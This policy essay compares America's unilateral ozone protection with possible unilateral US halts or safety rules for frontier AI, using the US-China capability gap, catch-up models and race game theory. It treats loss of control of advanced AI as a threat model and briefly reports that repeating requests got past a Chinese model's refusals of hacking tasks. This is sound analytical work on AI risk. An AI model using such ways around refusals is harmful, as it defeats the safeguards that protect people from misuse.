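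Orszag and Dinan, in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that perceived domestic gains and losses matter. They object that the climate estimates Sunstein used do not properly reflect the small chance of an enormous loss, which might be a government's main reason to act. Fear of such a loss may also have influenced ozone policy. In 1985 American negotiators warned that the ozone layer might suddenly collapse, and Europeans accused them of scare-mongering. Moore's estimate did not allow for a collapse. If that fear moved officials, they were responding to a perceived gain for Americans that nobody had calculated.

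Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, offers an alternative explanation based on trade, reading the negotiations as an attempt to export American rules. The United States already restricted CFCs, so a treaty would impose similar burdens on foreign competitors. Militello and Sunstein both explain the policy by national advantage, but they disagree about what the advantage was. This matters for the unilateral test because better health was a reason to cut CFCs even if no other country did, while equal treatment of competitors was a reason only if others cut them too. The cabinet papers contain both reasons, and they list avoiding the disadvantages of unilateral regulation as an important American objective, which fits Militello's account better than the idea of a government content to go ahead alone.

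### A statistical test across countries

If national gain explains ozone policy, it should explain other countries' behaviour too. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested this in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, using data on CFC emission cuts in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits took effect.

They treated the ozone layer as a pure public good, which every country enjoys whoever pays to protect it. In their theory, each government takes other countries' cuts as given and keeps cutting until one more tonne would cost its own people more than they would gain. Economists call the result a Nash equilibrium, because no country can do better by changing only its own choice. When countries have similar tastes, the theory implies that their cuts rise roughly linearly with national income.

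Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly straight line once they allowed for differences in taste, and a straight one when they left out possible outliers. Political and civil freedom significantly affected the size of the cuts, and latitude had a marginal effect. They concluded that countries had behaved as self-interest would predict. In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), they had suggested that the treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

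The data are a serious problem for this result. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that most of the emissions figures, which came from the World Resources Institute, were estimates used to fill gaps in the record. They overstated the cuts relative to government reports to UNEP, and the estimation method seems to have created a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the test with the UNEP data, the straight-line relationship did not hold.

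In reply, Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, argued that policymakers could respond only to the information they had, which came from the Institute. They also warned that the UNEP data might include stockpiles that major producers built up before switching to substitutes, which would distort the apparent cuts. Stockpiling is a reasonable worry about Wagner's test. The argument about policymakers' information is less convincing. It may explain what governments believed about one another, but a test of how much each country cut still needs accurate data on its cuts.

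Even with perfect data, the interpretation of the 1997 result would be uncertain. Larger economies used more CFCs and so had more to cut, whatever their motives. Sunstein, who cites the result to support his argument, accepts that some governments may have cut early because they expected the treaty. Expecting it could also have led governments to raise production. Stranlund (2002) found evidence that countries changed their production before the negotiations to obtain a more generous baseline, and that this raised world CFC output overall. Some of the later cuts may only have reversed this increase. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. The 1997 study is therefore weak evidence that countries would have protected the ozone layer without a treaty.

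### Britain, the European Community and the producers

European governments had access to the same science as the Americans but for years drew a different conclusion. In the early 1980s they considered the evidence speculative and the costs of regulation high. Britain, France and Italy led the resistance. British people were also at risk of skin cancer, so a lack of possible health benefits cannot fully explain the resistance.

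American firms had already given up most CFC aerosols, so the worldwide aerosol ban that the United States proposed in 1983 would have imposed costs mainly on other countries. European producers still sold CFCs for aerosols. They also exported many of their CFCs and CFC products, and these exports were an important source of foreign currency for Britain. The British government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest CFC producers, and industry warned of tens of thousands of lost jobs. The European public was also less worried about ozone than the American public.

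In 1984 the European Community proposed limiting new production capacity instead of banning aerosols. The United States and its allies rejected this because it would have cut emissions too little and frozen market shares, which would have hurt countries with no spare capacity. Each side proposed a policy that suited its own industry.

American producers had also resisted controls. DuPont lobbied against the most aggressive proposals, and in 1980 American producers and users of CFCs formed an alliance of about 500 companies to oppose regulation. In 1986 both DuPont and the alliance announced their support for international limits. Their reasons are still unclear. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the companies were worried about their reputations, but they may also have expected to beat foreign firms in the market for substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that American firms had already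 developed substitutes in secret.

The background papers for the May 1987 meeting show that the market for substitutes depended on the policy. DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and to need five or six years to reach the market. The higher price mattered little for most products, because CFCs were a very small part of their total cost. The bigger problem was getting companies to invest in substitutes. The EPA and others argued that a freeze alone would not bring in substitutes soon, because users could reduce their CFC use enough in cheaper ways to keep the price of CFCs down. A cut of half or more would raise the price enough to make substitutes worthwhile.

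This is a strong argument for the extra 30 percent cut. Moore counted the 78,700 deaths the cut would prevent, but not the value of an industry that could later replace CFCs altogether. Norman, DeCanio and Fan (2007), in *Opportunities and Challenges for the 20th Anniversary of the Montreal Protocol*, found that the cost of eliminating each unit of ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries fell over time, as firms gained experience and produced on a larger scale. A cost estimate made before a restriction takes effect can therefore be too high, partly because the restriction itself gives firms a reason to find cheaper methods.

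European policy changed as well. Grundmann attributes much of the shift to the election of Green members to the German parliament, and says that other European governments outmanoeuvred Britain. By 1990 the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out by 2000, and ICI saw commercial opportunities in substitutes.

### Why the United States still wanted a treaty

By the EPA's later figures, the United States would gain $2,202 billion more by persuading other countries to join than by acting alone.

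US law strengthened the case for a treaty. The Clean Air Act set a low threshold for regulation, and after an environmental group sued, a court had ordered the EPA to propose a decision on further controls by 1 December 1987. The State Department warned that if the negotiations failed, the courts would probably force the agency to regulate American industry on its own. The country would then bear most of the cost even without a treaty, so opponents of regulation could not avoid that cost by blocking one.

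American firms therefore had good reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules. The treaty's ban on imports from non-members served this purpose. Reagan also insisted that the treaty take effect only once most of the major producing and consuming countries had ratified it. White House staff wanted the negotiators to aim for well over half of these countries.

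## Choosing an AI policy to cost and estimating how much danger one state can remove

The EPA could cost ozone protection because it had a specific rule and a projection of what would happen without it. "Restraining AI" is too vague to cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, for example, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean a US commitment not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI. American developers could keep that commitment without slowing down. Before estimating *a*, an analyst has to say what developers must stop or start doing, for how long, and what they would have done otherwise.

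### Four policies and their baselines

The table defines four policies that a leading AI state could adopt alone. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at the time.

| Policy | What changes at home | Duration | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to frontier training | Developers train nothing more capable than the best existing model. They keep selling existing models and move their research computing to safety | 1 year | Developers train stronger models as fast as they can |
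| Binding safety requirements | Developers must pass safety tests and meet security standards before they train or release a frontier model | 5 years | Developers follow their own safety policies, which they can weaken |
| Public spending on safety | The government pays for extra safety research and publishes the results | 5 years | Companies and charities fund what they choose |
| Narrow biological safeguards | Developers must block help with making biological weapons, and sellers of synthetic DNA must screen orders | 5 years | Some firms do this voluntarily |

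A policy's costs and benefits are measured against what would have happened without it. If every American developer would have run a certain safety test anyway, a law requiring it brings no benefit and costs very little. The halt lasts only a year because the United States probably could not stop for much longer without losing its lead.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by asking how long ago the best American model was as capable as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many tests into one index and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

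In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found that it lagged the best American models by about eight months (CAISI 2026). CAISI calculated the lag by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The lag was very uneven across subjects. DeepSeek's model nearly matched the best American one in mathematics, but it scored 44 percent against 78 percent at converting software from one programming language to another, and 32 percent against 71 percent on hacking challenges. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private.

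The gap appeared to shrink in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the best American models at one kind of coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On a general index it trailed only the two newest American models, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). Government testers found a much larger gap in hacking, where Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

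Scores given as percentages can make the gap look smaller than it is. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's model of December 2025 scored only about 5 percent below OpenAI's model of the same month, but about the same as a small OpenAI model released nearly eight months earlier.

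By late November the gap seemed to be widening again, and Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Most of the measurements from 2026 are between four and nine months. The gap is probably shorter for everyday coding and longer for hacking.

### Computing power

A state can halt only the computing power it governs, so an analyst would like to know each country's share of the world's AI chips. These shares are hard to measure. Parekh (2026) describes in *AI* how Chinese companies have used American chips smuggled into China and others rented in data centres abroad. The US government has some control over the rented chips but very little over the smuggled ones.

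Estimates for individual models give a rough idea of the difference, though national shares cannot be worked out from them. Epoch AI estimates, in figures it labels speculative, that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and training Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of more than thirty to one. Yet Grok 4 scored only about two points higher on the index (147 against 145), and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher than both with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's computing power. An American lead in computing power therefore does not bring a proportionate lead in capability.

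Chinese researchers still take the shortage seriously. At a conference in Beijing, several said a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

### How many months a US halt would buy

If American developers stopped today, Chinese developers would need at least a few months to catch up. They might need longer than the time by which they now trail, because they progress partly by learning from American research and by training their models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. As they caught up, they would have less left to copy.

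The economist Li Gan works this out in a mathematical model. According to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the follower was keeping pace before the halt, then:

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. When u is close to zero, catch-up time equals the lead. When copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and catch-up takes twice as long as the lead.

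Gan's main example assumes a lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Both numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan used them to calculate the amount of copying. With the same lead but less copying, catch-up takes nine months if copying supplies 61 percent of progress and six months if it supplies none. A follower that copied nothing but had as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months.

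Copying is common. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). The review did not measure how much of China's progress comes from copying. For a lead of four to nine months, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of four to nine months with no copying and eight to eighteen months with 80 percent copying. Six to twelve months seems a reasonable central estimate of the catch-up time. If China were really only a couple of weeks behind, it would catch up within a month of a US halt.

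These are the months until Chinese models match today's American ones. If the danger comes only from much stronger models, a long halt could delay it longer, because Chinese developers would then have nobody to copy. In Gan's model, they would advance at about 13 percent of the American pace from that point. I doubt they would stay that slow, since the leading country would attract money and researchers.

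Estimates of how much a delay would reduce the risk from AI differ widely. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that each year of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe from superhuman AI by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent. In Gan's example, a one-year halt by the leader lowers the chance of catastrophe by 51 points. Gan assumes that developers move half of their computing power into safety research during the halt and that this research is very effective. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between the two figures. McAleese adds that a delay postpones any help advanced AI could give against other disasters, so it stops being worthwhile if those disasters add more than about one percentage point of risk a year.

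### Why cutting AI danger is unlike cutting CFCs

Any cut in CFCs helped, because ozone loss depended on total emissions. But a single badly controlled model might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, in which case one country's halt would remove one possible cause and leave the others.

Suppose two countries each have the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe that would harm both, and the two chances are independent. If one country stops for good, the total chance falls by p × (1 − p).

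| Chance from each country | Both continue | One stops | Share removed alone (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 99% | 90% | 0.09 |

The more dangerous AI is, the smaller the share of the danger that one country can remove. Someone who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly end in disaster should therefore expect little from a halt by one country, even though B, the benefit of a joint halt, would be enormous. A country acting alone removes the most danger in absolute terms when p is 50 percent.

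The two chances are unlikely to be independent in practice. Slowing one country gives the other more time to cause the catastrophe first, and Gan's model includes this effect. The table gives the percentage chance of a catastrophe anywhere when the follower continues at full speed. In the first three columns of figures, the danger ends when either country finishes developing AI that surpasses human scientists, perhaps because the winner can then protect everyone. In the last column, the other country finishes too. Gan chose the inputs as an illustration, so only the comparisons between rows are useful.

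| What the leader does | Total | Caused by leader | Caused by follower | Total if both finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80 | 67 | 13 | 99 |
| Halts for a year and works on safety | 29 | 19 | 10 | 94 |
| Halts for a year without safety research | 71 | 53 | 18 | 96 |
| Gives 25% of computing power to safety, without slowing down | 57 | 41 | 16 | 99 |
| Gives 25% to safety and under 1% to stronger models | 67 | 4 | 64 | 67 |
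| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 99 |

When the leader cuts its work on stronger models to under 1 percent of its computing power, the danger it causes falls by 63 points but the danger from the follower rises by 51. The follower's increase offsets about 80 percent of the leader's reduction, which is a form of leakage even though no factory, researcher or chip has moved.

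A joint one-year halt would reduce the total from 80 to 27 percent, and a one-year halt by the leader alone would reduce it to 29. For that policy, a = 51 / 53, or 0.96, far above the 0.38 for ozone. Acting alone compares less well with a longer joint halt, which the leader cannot match without being overtaken. Against a joint halt of two years, the leader's single year achieves 70 percent of the reduction if the first country to finish ends the danger, but only about 25 percent if both finish. The result depends heavily on whether the first country to build such AI could stop a catastrophe elsewhere, which no country has yet been able to test.

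### What determines the share for each policy

For a **halt**, the share depends mainly on how long the halt lasts compared with the catch-up time. A one-year halt that fits inside the American lead delays the world's frontier by a year. If the halt lasted five years and China caught up after one, the delay might be only a year or two, so *a* might be between 0.2 and 0.4. A longer halt is also more likely to drive talent and capital abroad. Few researchers would emigrate because of a one-year halt, and a company could not build a large data centre abroad in time to benefit. Over five years, many researchers and companies would have time and a reason to move.

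A state that is behind removes much less danger by halting alone. In Gan's example, if the follower stopped completely and the leader carried on, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 80 to 75 percent. As the follower, China would therefore remove at most 0.09 of the danger that a joint one-year halt would remove.

For **binding safety requirements**, the share of danger one state can remove depends on where the danger arises. If a model is dangerous only to its users, a government can protect its residents by applying the same rules to every model sold at home, including foreign ones, so the share could be close to 1. If the danger is that developers lose control of a model during training, domestic rules do nothing about foreign laboratories. The design of the rules also matters. In Gan's model, requiring developers to spend more computing power on safety helps, but a ceiling on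 monthly risk backfires because it slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, when the follower can catch up.

For **public spending on safety**, the share of the danger that the United States can remove alone depends on whether foreign developers use the results. The United States can fund this work without slowing down or giving up any of its lead, and anyone can copy a published method for free. But developers abroad may ignore methods that make their models slower or less useful. If they ignore every method, the spending makes only American models safer.

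The effect of **biological safeguards** depends heavily on open-weight models, whose internal parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Developers can monitor a model they run and ban users who misuse it. Once they publish the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and developers can't recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026.

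If open models lag by a similar amount in biology, which AISI did not test, American safeguards on closed models would keep each new dangerous ability out of general reach for only about half a year, though this would still give governments time to prepare. DNA screening should stay useful for longer, because an attacker who buys from an American supplier is screened whichever model gave the instructions. It does not stop an attacker abroad, and an epidemic could spread from there to the United States. China may be able to remove more of the biological danger than the United States can, since both of the leading open models that AISI tested were Chinese and Beijing could restrict their release.

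### Raising the share without a treaty

A leading state can try to slow its rivals as well as itself. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes Chinese developers as constrained "to some extent" by these controls. Even with the controls, they stayed an average of seven months behind and had narrowed the gap in some areas by mid-2026. They might have narrowed it further without the controls, but we cannot observe what would have happened.

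In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions with a new rule, and American developers cracked down on distillation, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access*. The rule restricts access to overseas data centres, and Chinese flagship models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5 are already late (The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026)). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). This is the best evidence so far that controls can slow Chinese developers, but it covers only a few weeks, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to stress the damage.

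Gan's model suggests that preventing copying would help more than restricting chips. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it to 14.9. If the leader used all the extra time for a longer halt, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 percent to 24 percent in the first case and to 18 percent in the second. These figures leave out the cost and difficulty of each measure. If losing overseas computing halved the speed of the follower's own research, the catch-up time would be about 16 months under the simple formula.

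Publishing safety methods makes the follower safer rather than slower. This matters most if both countries eventually finish. In Gan's example, a one-year halt by the leader then leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, but only 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. We have no comparable evidence about how often developers in one country adopt safety methods from another. Publishing can also conflict with slowing the follower, since anything a laboratory publishes about how its models work might help a rival improve its own. A government would want to share methods that make models safer without making them much more capable, and researchers disagree about how many such methods exist.

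### When a halt would make the danger worse

The share becomes negative if a halt hands the lead to a developer careless enough to outweigh the benefit of the delay. Suppose that the United States would certainly build the first dangerous model if it did not halt, and that the first country to build one determines the outcome. Let s be the chance that the halt hands the lead to China, and let d be the fall in American risk from the extra year of safety work. A halt then increases the danger when

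s × (Chinese risk − American risk) > (1 − s) × d

If American developers had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, Chinese developers had a 20 percent chance, and the year of safety work lowered the American risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guessed, the halt would do harm if it had more than a 9 percent chance of giving China the lead. If the year lowered the risk by five points, the threshold would be 33 percent. If Chinese developers were as careful as American ones, the halt could not do harm in this calculation, however likely China was to take the lead.

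The share is therefore negative only if the halt lasts long enough for China to take the lead and keep it, and Chinese developers are substantially less careful. A one-year halt might not be long enough. In Gan's example, the follower only just catches up after twelve months, and the leader then restarts with more computing power than it had before. But if the lead were four months and there were little copying, the United States would fall behind well before the year was over.

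Evidence on how careful Chinese developers are is limited. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks when government testers asked it to. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks, but that repeating the request a few times got around the refusals. These results suggest weak protection against misuse. They are much weaker evidence about whether Chinese developers would lose control of a more advanced model. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so they did not directly compare the two countries' protections.

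A US halt could also change how careful Chinese developers are. Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments afraid of American dominance might develop AI more recklessly to keep up. A halt could make Chinese developers more careful if it eased this fear, or less careful if Beijing saw it as a chance to take the lead.

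## How a rival's response changes the result

When the EPA estimated the costs and benefits of the US acting alone to protect the ozone layer, it ignored how other countries would react, but almost no error in predicting their reactions would have changed its result. Ignoring reactions could give the wrong answer for AI. The value to Americans of a US pause depends on whether China responds by speeding up or slowing down, and Chinese leaders would decide partly by guessing what the US would do next.

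### Leads, hostility and care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Much later work starts from this model. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's chance of avoiding a disaster equals its level of care, so a team that wins with a care level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Teams also have a level of enmity, which measures how much they mind losing to a rival. It ranges from 0, where a team is indifferent to who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

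If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Less enmity therefore has the same effect as a longer lead. For example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes half the possible care at an enmity of 0.6 and full care at an enmity of 0.3.

In this model, more teams usually mean more danger, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. With two teams at an enmity of 1, whose abilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's ability and 67 percent if everyone knows every team's. The chance rises because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Halving the enmity reduces the 67 percent to 42 percent. Each team chooses only once, so no team can use information to catch a rival breaking a promise.

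### When pausing is the best reply to a racing rival

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would gain by pausing its work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically useful work. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. The winner is the state that builds superintelligence first. If it keeps control of its system, it scores 1 and the other state scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states score −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence. The model gives a winner that raced a 15 percent chance of losing control, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and a winner that paused no chance.

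Who wins the race also depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty, σ. The faster state nearly always wins when σ is small, but the outcome is closer to random when σ is large.

According to the paper's appendix, a state should pause even though its rival is racing if

C > s × W × L × (e^b − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

Here s is the chance that a state that wins by racing keeps control (0.85), L is a state's chance of losing if both race (0.5 for two equal states), and b is a state's advantage from racing against a pausing rival, equal to (1 − s) / σ. If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, b is 1.5 and the threshold is about 8.9. This means that a catastrophe would have to be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good, with both measured from a safe loss. The threshold falls to 5.9 if W is 0.7, so that the loser shares some of the benefits. It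 falls to 2.2 if σ doubles, because racing then does less to secure a win.

A state needs a smaller C to justify pausing if it expects its rival to pause too. The table gives the thresholds for a state that expects its rival to pause and for one that expects its rival to race. It covers equal states and an unequal pair in which the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both raced. W is 1 and σ is 0.1 throughout.

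| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader of the unequal pair | Any C | C above 1.4 |
| Laggard of the unequal pair | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues name the four outcomes that these thresholds can produce. In "Preemption", both states race, as equal states do if C is below 1.6. "Trust" is a coordination problem, which equal states face if C is between 1.6 and 8.9. In "Safe Harmony", C is high enough for both to pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races, which happens in the unequal pair if C is between 1.4 and 3.6.

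Subversion is the closest match to the United States cutting CFCs alone, because the leader gains by pausing even though it knows the laggard will carry on. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15 to under 6 percent. By pausing alone, the leader removes a share a = 0.62 of the danger. That share would be 0.18 for one of two equal states and 0.03 for the laggard. The match with ozone is imperfect because a country that kept making CFCs could at most gain some extra sales, whereas the laggard here triples its chance of winning.

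The thresholds also suggest how one state's pause could become a joint one. If C is between 3.6 and 16.4, the laggard would race if the leader raced and pause if the leader paused. The leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, so both pause without a treaty. Nobody can yet convert a lead of four to nine months into a chance of winning, so we cannot tell which row of the table describes the United States.

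### A pause that keeps the leader in the race

These results assume that a pausing state continues towards superintelligence slowly and safely, and may still get there first. If one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the pausing state keeps an 18 percent chance of winning, and the world is safer only because of that chance. If it dropped out completely, its rival would win and the chance of catastrophe would stay at 15 percent. The state would give up its chance of winning for no benefit, however large C was. The model therefore fits strict safety rules, or a one-year halt that ends before China catches up, much better than a permanent ban.

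Other models leave out this chance and find no case for pausing alone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears identically in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying, and the players race however bad it would be. In the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a state that pauses while its rival races always does worse unless catastrophe is certain. Both in effect set a at zero, so no joint benefit is large enough to pass the unilateral test. The post's author accepts in a comment that the result changes if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, because a state that pauses then removes the danger from its own AI.

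Roussel and colleagues assume that taking more risk always makes developers faster. Under this assumption, raising the danger of racing from 15 to 30 percent raises the threshold for equal states from 8.9 to 21, which makes a pause harder to justify. If we hold the speed advantage fixed instead, the same increase in danger lowers the threshold to 3.1. Whether evidence that AI is more dangerous strengthens the case for pausing alone therefore depends on how much time developers actually save by taking more risk.

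*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both developers race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but "pacing" is. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

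Under pacing, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader can accept this because a follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. Once the two are level, both slow to the speed of safety research, if they are not already too far ahead of it. Suppose racing raises both developers' profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the speed of a race. Pacing together is then better for both if the danger from racing is equivalent to more than 10 percent a year.

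This is one of the more encouraging results for a US pause, but it assumes that a Chinese system would be no more dangerous than an equally capable American one. It also depends on how much each side can see of the other's work. If developers hide their newest systems, one can build a larger lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. A government that can respond has more to gain from inspections.

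### Fear of a rival and fear of disaster

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs that motivate a race also make racing self-defeating. A race for superintelligence makes sense only if the winner would get a decisive military advantage and governments know it. But a rival that believed this would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres, or steal its research, before the leader finished. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be exceptionally dangerous. The system would probably have to improve very fast to give a decisive advantage, which would leave little time to make it safe. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government, so an American victory might not protect democracy.

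They conclude that states face a coordination problem, which they call a trust dilemma, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. If a state that raced alone got 9 instead, the threshold would be 50 percent. In either case, a state does worse by holding back if its rival is certain to race. The argument therefore supports an agreement much more than acting alone.

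A government might reply that it fears a rival's victory more than an accident. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, they will build. This calculation leaves out the other dangers of racing. The decision would reverse if building also carried more than an 11 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, or if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 percent.

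*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a model in which the fear of losing affects how much a state must trust its rival before pausing, but not whether it prefers a joint pause to racing alone. That preference depends on the chance of catastrophe, and 10 percent is enough if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. At a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, and with losing as bad as winning is good, a state should pause if it is at least 63 percent confident that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 77 percent confident. The reply is therefore a strong objection to acting alone but a weaker one to a verified agreement.

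Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a compatible result in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). States tend to accelerate AGI development when they value being first more than they fear the risks. When they fear the risks more, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

### How long a joint pause could last

A leader that pauses alone uses up its lead. In Gan's model, even a leader that slows down must devote about 0.85 percent of its computing power to developing stronger AI to avoid being overtaken. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same and both can use the time for safety research.

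Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and another 4 for having full strategic control, which the two split equally if they both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. After subtracting costs, one country's scores are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
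| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Two countries deciding whether to pause AI development face a prisoner's dilemma. Compared with a race, a country gains 1.5 points if both pause and loses 0.4 if it pauses alone. To sustain a joint pause, they have to pay for monitoring that deters cheating. At first, even a 32 percent chance of catching a secret programme in time is enough, because the other country would then restart its own programme and the cheat's score would fall from 3.2 to 1.0.

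Computing power keeps growing during the pause, however, so a secret programme launched later would need less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it started when the pause began, 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. As the catch-up time shrinks, the countries need more intensive monitoring. Once it falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause in the main example, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them.

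| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |

These dates are illustrative because Gan chose the values and the monitoring costs, and they change a great deal if the risks are higher. If a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's main scenario, the pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so the risk of being caught would not deter the follower.

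The loss from pausing alone depends on how much a country values survival compared with control, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides those two values. If survival were worth more than 3 instead of 1, a country would do better to stay paused while its rival advanced than to join the race, so pausing alone would pass the unilateral test. But valuing survival that highly could also make the country poor at enforcing a treaty, because its threat to restart would not be credible and its rival could cheat safely. The temptation to cheat disappears only if survival is worth more than 8.

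### Small steps that change a rival's beliefs

A government might reasonably pause in the hope that its rival will follow, even if pausing fails the unilateral test. With Gan's scores, a pause that gains 1.5 if the rival follows and loses 0.4 if it does not is worth trying if the rival has more than a 21 percent chance of following. A step that loses only 0.02 is worth taking if it raises the chance of a joint pause by a little over one percentage point.

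Patell and Guest make a similar argument about preventive war. A rival might attack the United States to avoid domination by American AI, but only if it believes that AI can give a country the power to dominate others, that the United States is on course to get that power, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. If the rival doubts any of these, a small change in its beliefs may be enough to prevent an attack.

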